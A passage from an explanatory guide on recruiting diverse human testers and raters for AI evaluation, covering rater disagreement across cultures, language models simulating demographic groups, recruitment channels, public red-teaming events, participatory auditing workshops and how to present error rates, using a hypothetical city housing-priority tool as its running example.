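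About 10% of items in most of the datasets met this definition. One was an online comment that attacked the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries objected to it, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. The 10% figure is rough because as few as three raters could represent a group of countries, and any score above "completely safe" usually counted as an objection. With a stricter threshold, the share fell to about 3%.

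Adding cultural background to age, gender and ethnicity improved predictions in six of the eight datasets. DIVE was one of the exceptions, perhaps because all its raters lived in two similar countries. A panel that looks diverse in one country may therefore overlook objections common elsewhere.

For the housing tool, these results suggest that a tester's age or ethnicity is a poor predictor of how strict they will be in general. It may matter more in a particular case, such as whether a woman with a child should have to accept a room in a mixed shelter. Even then, whether a tester has fled violence may predict their verdict better than whether they are a woman, but the datasets record few experiences of that kind.

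### Language models as substitutes for groups

Recruiting 637 people is expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to answer as a member of a group would. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small version of Google's Gemma model. They measured the rank correlation between its scores and the human ratings, where 1 means that both rank the images in the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.02 without demographic instructions and 0.23 when the prompt named a gender, age band and ethnicity. Adding example ratings did not improve the results overall.

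The rise may have little to do with demographics. The prompt that named a group also explained that 0 meant safe and 4 very unsafe, while the other prompt gave only the range. A model that isn't told which end of the scale is unsafe can hardly match anyone's ratings. Even the best agreement was low, partly because each of the 30 groups supplied only about one rating per image, and a perfect model of a group's average would still often miss one person's opinion.

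Newer models have also had trouble predicting groups' verdicts. Saakyan and colleagues asked two smaller commercial models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to predict the verdicts of raters from their four groups of countries, and trained two other models to do the same. On two datasets, the models did better than a rule that labels everything unsafe. They did not consistently do better on the third, the only one with ratings from all four groups.

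The researchers suggest using trained models to find items that need a diverse panel. Their better model scored 0.72 on a measure that combines the share of sensitive items it flagged with the share of its flags that were correct. This is only slightly better than flagging every item, which would have scored about 0.67 because half of the items were sensitive.

### Stereotypes and flattened groups

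A model can match a group's average and still misrepresent the people in it, so Occhipinti and colleagues compared whole distributions of ratings. In one example, four men and four women rated the offensiveness of a Reddit comment on a five-point scale.

| | Not at all | 2 | 3 | 4 | Very |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The averages are identical, but the men's ratings cluster near the middle and the women's are divided. The men's ratings would match the women's if two of them moved down one step and one moved up two steps. That is four steps across four ratings, or an average of one step per rating. The greatest possible distance is four steps per rating, so the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

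When the researchers told a large Llama model to answer as a woman, it gave an 84% probability to "not at all offensive", although the real women were far from unanimous. Critics say simulation flattens groups in this way, because it substitutes one typical member for people who disagree with each other. Orlikowski and colleagues make the same objection and suggest learning from individuals' past ratings, which preserves differences within a group but requires real people to supply the ratings.

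Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 openly available models on offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. Without a demographic profile, the models generally matched White and college-educated raters best. Adding a profile helped models trained only to continue text. But when models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, judged offensiveness as a Black rater, their similarity to real Black raters fell by 0.074 on average. This is like moving three in ten ratings one step further from the real raters' answers. The loss was 0.035 for women and for Asian raters, and 0.087 for Black women.

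The models seem to have followed stereotypes about who takes offence. The next table uses a scale from 0 to 1 to compare real differences from the average rater with the shifts that the profiles caused in instruction-trained models.

| Group and task | Real difference | Shift in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
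| White raters, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian raters, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models predicted too large a difference for Black raters, a difference for women that did not exist, and a difference in the wrong direction for Asian raters' views of politeness. Larger models matched people better overall, but the profiles did not help them more than they helped smaller models. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, however, and all the data came from English texts, so the result may not hold for the strongest commercial models.

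*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested leading models as survey respondents. The models reproduced the direction and rough size of differences between job roles and education levels, but added a small gender difference that the human answers lacked. They were also so similar to each other that combining several added little variety. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), the profile that best predicted a group was not always the one that described it. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) found that changing a simulated person's age, gender or student status made little difference to the answers. It also found that models could match human moral judgements while attributing different motives to the people they judged.

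### Correcting a model with human ratings

Mehrotra and colleagues propose having a model rate everything and people rate a small sample. The researchers then use the model's errors on that sample to correct its estimates for each group. In one version the sample is random, while in the other, software learns which groups the model gets wrong and requests more human ratings from them.

The study covered eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reports GPT-5.2's results in most detail. The table shows how far GPT-5.2's estimates of average offensiveness were from the human averages. The corrected estimates used 200 human ratings out of 1,000.

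| Method | Average error across age groups, in percentage points | Error for people aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Model without a profile | 20.1 | 27.9 |
| Model with a demographic profile | 19.7 | 28.4 |
| Model with example ratings | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| Correction from a random sample | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Correction focused on difficult groups | 6.0 | 5.2 |

Correcting the model with real ratings removed most of its errors, whereas telling it whom to imitate barely changed them. Focusing on difficult groups helped the over-50s slightly but made the average worse. For politeness, the model given a profile did about as well as the corrected versions, so an organisation can only find out whether a model is good enough for its own task by checking it against human ratings.

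The correction also requires some work from the people whom models represent worst. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that these people are often members of marginalised groups, and want organisers to tell them about the extra work and pay them for it. The method needs at least a few willing raters from every group whose opinion it estimates. For the housing tool, that would mean finding people who have recently fled violence and have no county records.

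## How testers are found and recruited

In the rating studies, a tester's age or ethnicity only weakly predicted their verdicts. Their experiences may matter more, but it is harder to recruit for those. An online panel can supply women aged 25 to 34 within hours, but it has no category for people like applicant B, who sleeps in a car with her child and has good reason not to tell strangers where she is.

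Organisers first work out whom the system affects, decide what they need the sample for and choose a recruitment channel. Then they remove obstacles to taking part, pay participants and record who came. Early mistakes are hard to repair because organisers never invite groups they overlooked at the start.

### Working out who is affected

*RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examines recruitment in 37 projects that involved outsiders in designing, building or monitoring AI systems. It sorts the people in these projects into six roles, which organisers can use as a checklist. One person can hold several roles.

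| Role | Projects that involved it, out of 37 | Example for the housing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Decision users | 24 | Housing officers |
| Data creators | 23 | Hospital clerks and police officers who write the records |
| Collaborators | 17 | A women's refuge that helps to run the test |
| Decision subjects | 14 | Applicants |
| Clients | 9 | The housing department that bought the tool |
| Regulators and governing bodies | 6 | The regulator, the city council |

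Decision subjects took part in well under half of the projects. Some teams explained why they left people out. One team, which built a tool for healthcare workers, said patients were hard to engage and only indirectly connected to the tool. Kim, Balloli and colleagues chose the projects for their variety, so the counts don't measure how common each role is across the field.

The checklist also has gaps. The neighbour whose calls to the police help create jail records fits none of the six roles. And if a city reads "decision subjects" as "applicants", it will start from its list of 400 names and miss people who have given up applying, never heard about the flats, or fear that an application would lead a violent partner to them. The tool affects them too, because it was built around people who apply and have records. A shelter worker could probably describe several such people, so the city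 should show its map to a few outsiders before it recruits anyone.

Who is recruited also depends on who does the recruiting. Researchers started the recruitment in 24 of the 37 projects and participants in only five. Kim, Balloli and colleagues also describe a campaign in which workers gathered their own data on wages set by an algorithm. A tenants' union testing the housing tool would probably begin with people the tool had turned away, while the housing department might begin with its officers.

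### Deciding what the sample is for

To discover unknown faults, the city needs testers whose experiences differ as much as possible. It might look for 15 people, including a man just out of prison, a deaf applicant and a woman who has fled violence, and stop recruiting when new testers no longer find new faults. The group doesn't have to mirror the population, so it would be misleading to report that "40% of testers" disliked a ranking.

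To estimate what share of residents would put B ahead of A, the city needs a much larger, random sample. It could post invitations to addresses drawn from a register, though this would miss people without an address.

Comparing applicants with other residents needs yet another design, because a random sample of 600 from the city's 200,000 residents would contain only about one of the 400 applicants. The city would have to recruit the two groups separately, perhaps 100 people from each. The DIVE researchers also recruited their groups separately.

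### Channels and the people they miss

Of the 37 projects, 22 recruited through organisations such as charities, universities and employers. Seventeen used advertising and media, including social networks, crowdwork sites, radio, loudspeakers, bus stops and bicycle shops. Ten used personal networks and six used events. Many projects combined channels, which makes sense because each one misses different people.

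| Channel | Tends to reach | Tends to miss | Possible use for the housing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online panel with quotas | People who regularly answer surveys for money | People without a reliable phone or internet connection | Asking residents to judge rankings |
| Community organisation | People it already helps | People who distrust it or have never heard of it | Finding women who have fled violence |
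| Street or site | People who use a shelter, library or clinic | People who stay out of sight | Finding applicants and people who never applied |
| Standing paid group of local testers | Residents who can keep coming back | People whose lives are unstable | Checking each new version |
| Vendor | People with experience of rating work | People outside the vendor's pool | Judging large batches of cases |
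| Public event | Students, professionals and enthusiasts | People who can't travel or take time off | Probing the city's chatbot |
| Open website | People who hear about it and care | Everyone else, in unknown proportions | Collecting complaints |

A quota is a fixed number of places for each group. Once the places for women over 60 are full, for example, the panel turns away any more women over 60. Quotas control the mix of traits that the organisers thought to count, but everyone on the panel still signed up to answer surveys. Quotas can also go unfilled, as STAR's organisers found.

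Community organisations can reach people who are not registered with any panel. In two of the 37 projects, the housing interviews by Kuo and colleagues and a study of HIV prevention among homeless young people, the teams worked through people or organisations that already served the groups they wanted to reach. But recruiting through a refuge misses women who have not found one. Recruiters could meet these women at food banks or in car parks where people sleep. They would have to do this discreetly, because if a poster invited women who have fled violence to a particular room on a particular evening, their partners could read it too and learn where to find them.

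With a standing group of local testers, the city doesn't have to recruit new people for each test. People Powered's *Testing the AI* recommends Citizen User Testing Groups, which pay members of a tool's intended community to try it. People Powered claims that this ensures representative results, but that is too strong. Payment widens the pool, but the testers are still people who chose to volunteer. Regular testers also become familiar with the system, so by the sixth round they may no longer notice what confuses a first-time applicant.

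### A very large sample of volunteers

Open websites can attract far more people than any other channel. The Moral Machine, an experiment on whom a driverless car should spare, collected about 40 million decisions in ten languages. Its participants were self-selected and disproportionately young, male and college-educated. Kim, Balloli and colleagues classify the project as consultation, a form of participation that gives people little power over the result.

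A larger sample of volunteers does not correct such a skew. Suppose 62% of a city's residents would prefer B to A, but 75% of the kind of people who visit a website about the issue would. A survey of ten thousand visitors will then produce a figure close to 75%, and a survey of a million will produce one even closer, so the result will look more precise but still be wrong for the city.

Researchers often try to repair the skew by reweighting, which makes each answer from an under-represented group count for more:

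weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the sample.

If men make up 70% of the visitors but half of the city, each man's answer counts as 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71, and each woman's as 0.5 ÷ 0.3, or about 1.67. If 60% of the men and 80% of the women favour B, the unweighted result is 66% and the weighted one is 70%.

The weighted result is right only if the women who visited the site answer as other women in the city would. Women who choose to spend an evening on moral dilemmas may differ from the others in ways that no form records, and a weight of 1.67 amplifies any such difference. Reweighting also can't represent a group with no members in the sample, such as people without internet access.

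Weighting also makes a sample less informative when a group has very few members in it. If 20 of 1,000 visitors are over 65 in a city where a fifth of the residents are, weighting counts each of those 20 people ten times. The weighted sample is then about as informative as a random sample of 377, by a standard formula that divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares.

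The Moral Machine's clearest results probably hold despite these problems. For example, it is hard to imagine a skew large enough to produce the near-universal preference for humans over animals. A narrow majority in one country deserves much less trust, and so would a narrow majority for B on the city's website.

### Raters from vendors and research teams

Companies that supply raters offer more control over who takes part. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) used them for a set of 6,448 test cases from Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. A typical case combines a short question with a picture, such as "Should I gift this?" with a photo of a clock. In Chinese, the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral. Only raters who know the culture will see why "yes" is a bad answer, so the results depend on recruiting such people.

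Three raters judged each answer. The records for India, Korea and Singapore show how small the pools were.

| Raters | Number | Found through | Background on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Tamil | 4 | Vendor | Two women and two men, all Hindu |
| India, Hindi | 4 | Vendor | Two women and two men, all Hindu |
| India, English | 4 | Vendor | Two women and two men: two Muslims, a Hindu and a Catholic |
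| Korea, English | 9 | Vendor | Partial survey data, with most respondents in Seoul |
| Korea, Korean | 9 | Research partners | Eight graduate students and one researcher |
| Singapore, Malay | 9 | Vendor | Partial survey data, religion not collected |
| Singapore, Tamil | 6 | Vendor | Partial survey data, religion not collected |

With four people in a language group and three votes on each answer, replacing one person could change many verdicts. All eight Tamil and Hindi raters in India were Hindu, so they might easily pass an answer that a Muslim would find insulting. This matters because Parrish and colleagues found that religious and mythological insensitivity explained more of the problems in the Indian cases than in those from elsewhere.

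The nine Korean-language raters also co-authored the study. They knew the language and the culture, but they were young, highly educated and had a stake in the project. Their agreement was about 0.5, compared with more than 0.9 among the vendor's raters, who judged the English versions. The two groups differed in language, cases and recruitment, so it is unclear which difference caused the gap.

Raters for the project had to be fully bilingual in English and the local language and have relevant work experience. Bilingual raters can follow the English instructions and compare versions of a case. But requiring English excludes people who speak only Tamil or Hindi, who can't switch to English when a chatbot's answer in their language is poor.

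### Public red-teaming events

Red teaming used to be even more selective. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) observed that it traditionally excluded the many people who lack advanced technical skills. Organisers of public events have tried to include them, with uneven results.

| Event | Who took part | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, 2023 | Conference visitors and invited students | 2,244 |
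| United States, online, 2024 | Adult residents who signed up | 457 enrolled |
| Singapore, in person, 2024 | Experts found through institutes in nine countries | 54 |
| Singapore, online, 2024 | People from seven countries | 308 |
| Singapore, 2026 | People from 14 countries | Over 80 |

The first event took place at DEF CON, a hacker conference. According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, the 2,244 participants included 220 students from 18 states, whom the non-profit SeedAI had flown in. A Business Wire press release, *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, describes this group as community college students and others from organisations usually left out of new technology. The group made up about a tenth of the participants, and most of the rest were presumably already attending the conference.

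KQED reported that testers had 50-minute sessions at 156 laptops, and that the queue sometimes exceeded a hundred people. Enthusiasts may not mind such a queue, but a parent with a small child probably would.

Singapore's government agency for digital technology, IMDA, recruited for cultural knowledge instead. It asked a partner institute in each of nine Asian countries to help find experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the experts looked for stereotypes in the answers of four language models, in English and their own languages, using ordinary requests rather than hacking tricks. They found about 30 accepted examples each in half a day. The 308 online participants, who had 12 days, found about six each. Expertise may not explain the whole difference, because the online participants worked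 unsupervised and could log in whenever they liked.

The choice of partner affects who takes part. The University of Tokyo (2024), Japan's partner, reported that the country's six participants came from two universities, a research centre for language models, the national AI safety institute and a deep learning association. Three of these five bodies specialise in AI, though the organisers were looking mainly for knowledge of culture and language.

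Before testing, the participants from each country chose the three kinds of bias that worried them most. They often chose gender, geography and socio-economic status. No country's participants put disability or sexual orientation in their top three, although Korean participants mentioned prejudice against wheelchair users and Indonesian participants mentioned hostility to gay people. With about six experts per country, it is impossible to tell whether the ranking reflects the concerns of the country or only those of the people invited. IMDA concedes that such small groups may not represent a country's diversity. An extra category allowed testers to pursue biases outside the main list. Singapore's participants put religion in their top three, which makes it more unfortunate that the Pluralis vendor did not record the religion of its raters there.

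IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a new round with 14 partner institutes and again about six people per country. This round covered data leaks rather than bias.

### Screening for understanding

The American event in the table was the most open to the public. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an online exercise, run with the US standards agency NIST, that any US resident aged 18 or over could join. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant give false information and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers had specifically invited members of several professions, including AI researchers, security specialists and lawyers, so most participants may still have been professionals.

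The organisers chose testers for a second, in-person exercise from the 30 highest scorers. They report that the team had a broad range of backgrounds but give no breakdown. The selection makes sense if the aim is to find as many weaknesses as possible in two days. But a high score shows skill at breaking a film guide, and someone without that skill can still immediately recognise an insult to their religion. An organisation that wants both abilities can recruit for them separately, with some people probing the system and others judging its answers.

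The city has the same problem with the housing tool. A tester who thinks that a score of 10 means "least urgent" will give useless verdicts, so the city needs to check that testers understand the score. But if it recruits only people who pass a written quiz, it may lose applicants who read slowly, speak another language or slept badly in a car. It could explain the score first, ask the questions aloud if necessary, and explain again after a wrong answer. This takes more staff time, and a few people may still not understand. They can describe what happened to them when they applied without understanding the score.

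### Why recruitment depends on relationships

Kim, Balloli and colleagues also interviewed five researchers who had recruited people for AI projects. All five relied heavily on people they already knew, and approaching strangers worked less well. One, whose colleague had emailed dozens of local charities and got no collaborations, suggested showing examples of past projects. Another compared an unexpected offer of paid research to odd marketing, and suggested stressing the pay and explaining what new and important things the group could contribute.

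Silence can also be a sign of distrust. One interviewee said that researchers inherit the consequences of whatever their university has done to a community. The housing department would have a similar problem with people it has turned down for a flat.

A good relationship with one organisation can lead to others. One interviewee met many local groups through an organisation that brought them together. Another interviewee's collaboration with a charity, however, collapsed just before the algorithm was due to go into use, although the charity's head had been enthusiastic. The interviewee thought that inviting the charity to far more meetings, including technical ones, might have prevented this. These explanations come from researchers in the team's own circle. Nobody interviewed the community groups, who might remember events differently.

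Recruiting through personal contacts also narrows the sample. One interviewee made cold calls because otherwise "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests". Organisations' own interests can affect whom they send. A refuge that depends on the city for funding, for example, may hesitate to send its angriest clients to test the city's tool. The city could reduce this risk by recruiting through several organisations and at other sites.

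A person who gives organisers access to a community can also end up speaking for it. The same can happen to the only deaf applicant on a panel, because the others may turn to her whenever disability comes up and treat her answer as the view of all deaf people. That would be unreliable, since members of even the most cohesive group in the DIVE study often disagreed with one another. Recruiting three or four deaf applicants would at least make their disagreements visible. If the city can find only one, the organisers can ask for her own view of a ranking rather than the view of deaf people in general.

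### Getting people into the room

People who sign up for a workshop may not attend. *When no one shows up (at first)* (Munarini, 2025) describes a workshop on fairness in AI hiring tools for people aged roughly 18 to 35 who were not AI experts and belonged to a group that employers might discriminate against. A youth organisation promoted it on social media and found a free room. Ten people registered, but only one was there when the workshop was due to start.

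Munarini waited, and within forty minutes three more people arrived. Two of them had never registered, so it seems that only two of the ten who signed up came. The four talked as one group, and Munarini found the discussion richer and easier to follow than in larger sessions. Munarini may be right, but was judging their own session, which had nearly failed. The four were also people who had a free afternoon or evening and enough interest to spend it on the session.

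Several things may explain why the others did not attend. Nobody was paid. The workshop was held on its own, whereas Munarini had attached the other sessions to larger events and drew 14 people to one and 11 to another. Munarini wanted cautious people to feel safe, so the registration form did not ask for names or email addresses, which made it impossible to send reminders. Munarini suggests calendar files or anonymous confirmation systems as a compromise.

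If only two in ten registered people come, a city that wants 12 testers needs 60 registrations. One session is a poor basis for a forecast, but it shows why counting sign-ups is not enough. Removing the obstacles would probably be cheaper for the city than finding 60 people. For B, that could mean a session during school hours with childcare, a bus fare paid in advance, and a room at the refuge rather than the town hall. Kim, Balloli and colleagues found that teams in their collection had used online sessions and flexible hours to let more people take part. Online sessions would suit a housing officer, but B may have no quiet place to sit and little battery left.

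Testers should also be paid for their time, including travel and training. One interviewee in the study by Kim, Balloli and colleagues pointed out that the partner organisation needs money too, since its staff spend time finding and supporting people. A refuge worker who phones 20 women, arranges childcare and sits in on the session may work more hours than any tester. Another interviewee found such projects harder to fund than work on defence and security.

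Payment can pressure people with very little money into taking part. Applicants may also think that testing the tool will move them up the list, or that criticising it will move them down. The city should tell them that neither will happen, and they would be more likely to believe this if an outside organisation held their names and never shared them with the housing department. The city should also check that payment won't reduce anyone's benefits.

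### What to record, and what to leave out

Readers of a test report need to know who the testers were and how the team recruited them. The teams in 20 of the 37 projects had not fully documented how they recruited every group involved. The interviewees told Kim, Balloli and colleagues much more than they had published, especially about personal contacts and failed attempts. One interviewee thought failures were almost more useful to learn about than successes.

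For the housing tool, a useful record would list the groups on the original map, the channel used to reach each one, and how many people the organisers invited, how many agreed and how many came. It would also include refusals and known gaps. One interviewee left out a group because the legal and ethical approvals might have added years to the project, but later regretted it and felt that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. If a report mentions such a decision, readers at least know which group's objections are missing.

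Recording the testers' own traits is more delicate. Without data on religion, nobody can check whether a panel in Singapore included Muslims, but people may fear what an organisation will do with such data, and some will stay away if a form asks for it. The Pluralis team ran a voluntary, anonymous survey in Singapore and for the Korean vendor group, and only 34 of the 107 contributors who received it replied. Because nobody can match an anonymous answer to that person's ratings, the survey can describe roughly who took part but can't show whether women and men judged the cases differently.

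Organisers can avoid some of this conflict by asking only for traits they plan to use. If the city wants to know whether people who have fled violence judge rankings differently, it needs to know whether each tester has fled violence and perhaps their age, but not their name, address or date of birth. The refuge could keep the contact details for reminders and payments and give each woman a code to write on her ratings, so the city would receive codes instead of names. On a panel of 15, even "woman, 29, one child, fled violence" might identify B to someone who knows her, so the published report should give only counts for the whole panel.

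## Explaining the system to people without AI expertise

The refuge worker has to know roughly what the housing tool does before she can test it. If she thinks the score reflects how long people have waited, she will report faults that don't exist and may miss the one in case H-07. She needs a good test model. The source code would not help her, and neither would a brochure that calls the tool fair and accurate.

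For the housing tool, the test model would have to cover at least five things.

| What testers need to know | For the housing tool | What it could help them notice |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To house first the people who would suffer most from another year without a home | The tool predicts hospital, psychiatric and jail events, which are not the same as suffering |
| Data | County records of those events | Applicant B has no records |
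| Workings | More records usually mean a higher score | People who avoid hospitals look healthy |
| Errors | How many people in danger the tool misses, and who they are | It may miss one group more than another |
| Setting | An officer offers flats from the top of the list | Officers may not feel free to depart from it |

Most people could probably follow four of these rows after a short talk. The errors row is harder because it involves rates, and the usual fairness measures are calculated from those rates.

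### What people ask about a system

Organisers can either guess what testers want to know about a system or let them ask. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) took the second approach in interviews with 24 people aged 25 to 89 who had little or no experience with AI. Half of them heard about an algorithm that a private company had developed for Austria's public employment agency. The algorithm used traits such as age, education and nationality to score job-seekers' chances of finding work, and counsellors would have used the score when choosing support for them. Privacy objections halted the project in 2021, and the algorithm never went into use. The other half heard about a wristband for older people that raises an alarm when the wearer falls and also tracks sleep, movement and eating.

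Each participant had to vote on whether to adopt the system, as if in a referendum. Before voting, they had half an hour to question a researcher, who answered from prepared public information and tried not to express an opinion. They asked their own questions for the first 15 minutes, and for the next 15 they could also consult a list of questions that earlier researchers had collected from AI developers and designers.

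| Subject | Questions asked | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the system | 187 | What mistakes does it make? |
| Use in practice | 89 | How can someone correct an error? |
| Background | 69 | Why does anyone want this system? |
| Data | 43 | Is the sample large enough? |

The counts partly reflect the developers' list. Participants asked most of their questions about data, and many about technical details, only after reading it. Without the list, they still asked about mistakes and about which personal traits affect the score.

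Nine of the participants were domain experts: six job counsellors, two care workers and a doctor. The other 15 were people such a system might score or monitor, or their relatives. The counsellors asked most of the questions about how the company had built the algorithm, and compared the answers with their own experience of software contractors. One counsellor asked whether there would still be room for conversation, because some job-seekers open up only at the third or fourth meeting. A job-seeker asked to see the results of any analysis and wanted to know whether there was a right of appeal. Several participants asked how the system would handle their own cases.

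The type of system affected participants' questions more clearly than the role did. Of the 31 questions about which traits the system considers, 28 were about the employment algorithm. Of the 31 about everyday operation, 30 were about the wristband, such as whether you can shower with it. Participants who saw high risks tended to ask why an institution wanted the system, and those who saw low risks asked how it worked. An explanation that covers only how the housing tool works would therefore suit people who already trust the city.

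The explanations did not make most people feel better informed. Of the 23 who rated their understanding before and after, four rated it higher the second time, six lower and 13 the same. Nine became more confident in their decision, and their confidence did not seem to depend on their understanding. A lower rating can be a good sign, since one participant realised they didn't understand the system only by talking about it.

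Participants rated themselves, and some had generous standards. An 80-year-old with a high rating cited late-night television programmes about AI. To find out whether a tester understands the housing tool, the city should instead ask them to predict whether a man with six hospital visits would score higher or lower if the hospital lost his file.

Some participants sensed that they were missing something but couldn't say what. Others wanted to rely on someone else's judgement, and one wanted to start by asking, "Would you have said yes to this system?" A few had little interest in understanding the system because they expected the agency to ignore them. A better leaflet wouldn't help this last group, who need a reason to believe that their answers matter.

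### The PHAWM workshops

Auditing a system is harder than voting on one, because an auditor must work out what could go wrong and how to detect it. The Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM) project, which the University of Glasgow leads, is developing ways for people without AI expertise to work out both. It began in May 2024, will run for 47 months, and brings together seven universities and 25 partner organisations, including Public Health Scotland.

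*Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of workshops on two health-related systems. SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission) estimates how likely a patient is to need emergency hospital admission within a year, and Scotland's health service already uses it. SAM, the School Attachment Monitor, is a Glasgow prototype that analyses recordings of children aged 5 to 9 to help psychologists and psychiatrists assess the bond between child and carer.

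According to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026), the 17 participants were patient representatives, teachers and parents, all of whom might one day use one of the systems or be affected by its decisions. They had to identify the systems' possible impacts, work out how to measure those impacts, and suggest how auditing software should guide people like them.

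An early report on the SPARRA workshops (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025, in *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy*) describes the procedure in more detail. The researchers chose 12 people from 96 applicants, giving priority to under-represented and marginalised groups, and paid them £40 for each two-hour workshop.

1. In the first workshop, all 12 discussed when SPARRA needs an audit, who should carry it out and what information the auditors would need. They then filled in a grid of the people SPARRA might affect and whether each effect was good or bad, and invented characters who might act as auditors.
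2. Ten returned for the second. The researchers had condensed the negative effects into seven harms, and participants rated each one for likelihood and impact. After an introduction to the measures that SPARRA's performance and fairness checks already use, they devised their own, first alone and then in groups.
3. Nine came to the third, where they sketched the screens of an auditing tool.

Participants wanted detailed figures on data and performance, along with the policies on privacy, sustainability, transparency and deployment. Across the project's workshops, people also wanted a clear account of what a system is for and who is running the audit. Schmude and colleagues' participants had similarly asked about the motives behind a system. The researchers worry that so much information could overwhelm auditors, and see careful screen design as part of the solution.

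Participants found harms fairly easily but did not always describe them precisely. The seven harms received similar ratings, but the one that stood out as most important was that inaccurate scores could delay diagnosis for patients with little access to resources. Participants assumed that SPARRA would have too little data on these patients to score them properly. This is close to the fault in case H-07, and patients and members of the public identified it without being shown a case like B's.

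The 2026 paper also reports that participants named impacts missing from existing classifications of AI risks and harms. The University of Glasgow adds that the systems' developers did not seem to have thought of some of the participants' points. This supports the case for first-hand testers, but an impact can be missing from a published list and still be fairly easy to identify, and the claim about developers is the researchers' impression.

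Participants nevertheless wanted a list of harms to work from. Organisers can reasonably provide one, but they should probably wait until testers have written down their own concerns, so that the list can add to those concerns without replacing them. Schmude and colleagues' participants asked many questions only after reading the developers' list, so a list clearly affects what people think about.

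The workshops also changed what the researchers thought an audit should record. They had planned to look for risks and harms, but participants wanted to record benefits as well. For example, a high SPARRA score may get a patient help early, and auditors who leave out such benefits can't judge whether the system is worth having. Participants also felt constrained by the choice between pass and fail, and suggested a third verdict for impacts that fit neither. A tester of the housing tool could use it if they thought B should rank higher but couldn't say whether above or below A.

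O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson's *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing* describes a related approach in PHAWM's guide for auditors. The guide is a diagram that starts with whether the system predicts something or generates content, then moves to how much of its inner workings the auditors can see. Auditors can click on a step to open further documentation and hover over technical words to see definitions. The guide uses "event" for an impact because O'Hara and colleagues consider the word "harm" subjective. Auditors rate each event for likelihood, size and whether it is good or bad. "Event" leaves room for benefits, but it is a cold word for a missed diagnosis and might make testers less inclined to look for trouble. The guide was a prototype when they described it, and they had yet to test it across different fields. In February 2026 the project released a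 free auditing tool, according to the University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026).

Participants found it much harder to measure impacts than to name them. In the SPARRA workshops they needed a lot of time to devise measures, and often could not find one that related directly to the harm. They wanted to use income or employment status to identify patients with little access to resources, but SPARRA's underlying data includes neither. Running the test would therefore require collecting more data, which the researchers say developers may have to do. This finding is useful because an engineer who started from the available data might never have thought of income.

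Fringi, one of the paper's first authors, said that step-by-step prompts and examples of existing measures helped. People responded well to them, though this does not show that the resulting measures were sound.

### An error table for 100 applicants

A worked example makes it easier to see why measures cause trouble. Suppose the city finds 100 people who applied for a flat two years ago and stayed homeless for the next year, so it knows what happened to them. It runs the housing tool on their old records and treats any score of 7 or more as urgent. It counts any of the hospital, psychiatric or jail events that the tool predicts as a crisis. The city then puts the results in a table that engineers call a confusion matrix.

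| | Had a crisis | Had no crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Tool marked as urgent | 32 | 10 |
| Tool did not mark as urgent | 8 | 50 |

An engineer might summarise this as an accuracy of 82%, a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 17%. All three figures are correct, but they describe different groups. The 82% refers to all 100 people, the 20% to the 40 who had a crisis, and the 17% to the 60 who did not. A tester who adds the last two will conclude that the tool is wrong about 37% of people, when it is wrong about 18%.

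The vocabulary makes this worse. A negative result on a medical test is usually good news, but here a false negative is a person in danger whom the tool did not mark as urgent.

Counts of people avoid most of this confusion:

- Forty people went on to have a crisis. The tool picked out 32 of them and missed 8.
- Sixty people had no crisis. The tool marked 10 of them as urgent anyway.

Research supports this kind of rewriting. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people who struggle with numbers understand a risk better as "3 out of 10" than as "30%". It also describes an experiment in which Shen and colleagues redesigned confusion matrices for people without technical training. People understood the matrices significantly better when the labels used terms from the situation and a flow chart showed the direction in which to read the data.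 For the housing tool, the chart would start with 100 people, split them into the 40 who had a crisis and the 60 who did not, and then split each group by what the tool did.

The counts also make it easier to question the figures. An accuracy of 82% is less impressive when a tool that marked nobody as urgent would still be right about the 60 people who had no crisis. A refuge worker might ask what happened to women who were beaten but never went to hospital. The table counts them among those who had no crisis, and redesigning its labels would not reveal that.

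### Two fairness measures with opposite verdicts

Now suppose that 50 of the 100 people had been homeless for years and the other 50 had lost their homes only recently.

| | Long homeless | Newly homeless |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 50 |
| Had a crisis | 30 | 10 |
| Had a crisis and marked as urgent | 24 | 8 |
| Had no crisis but marked as urgent | 6 | 4 |
| All marked as urgent | 30 | 12 |

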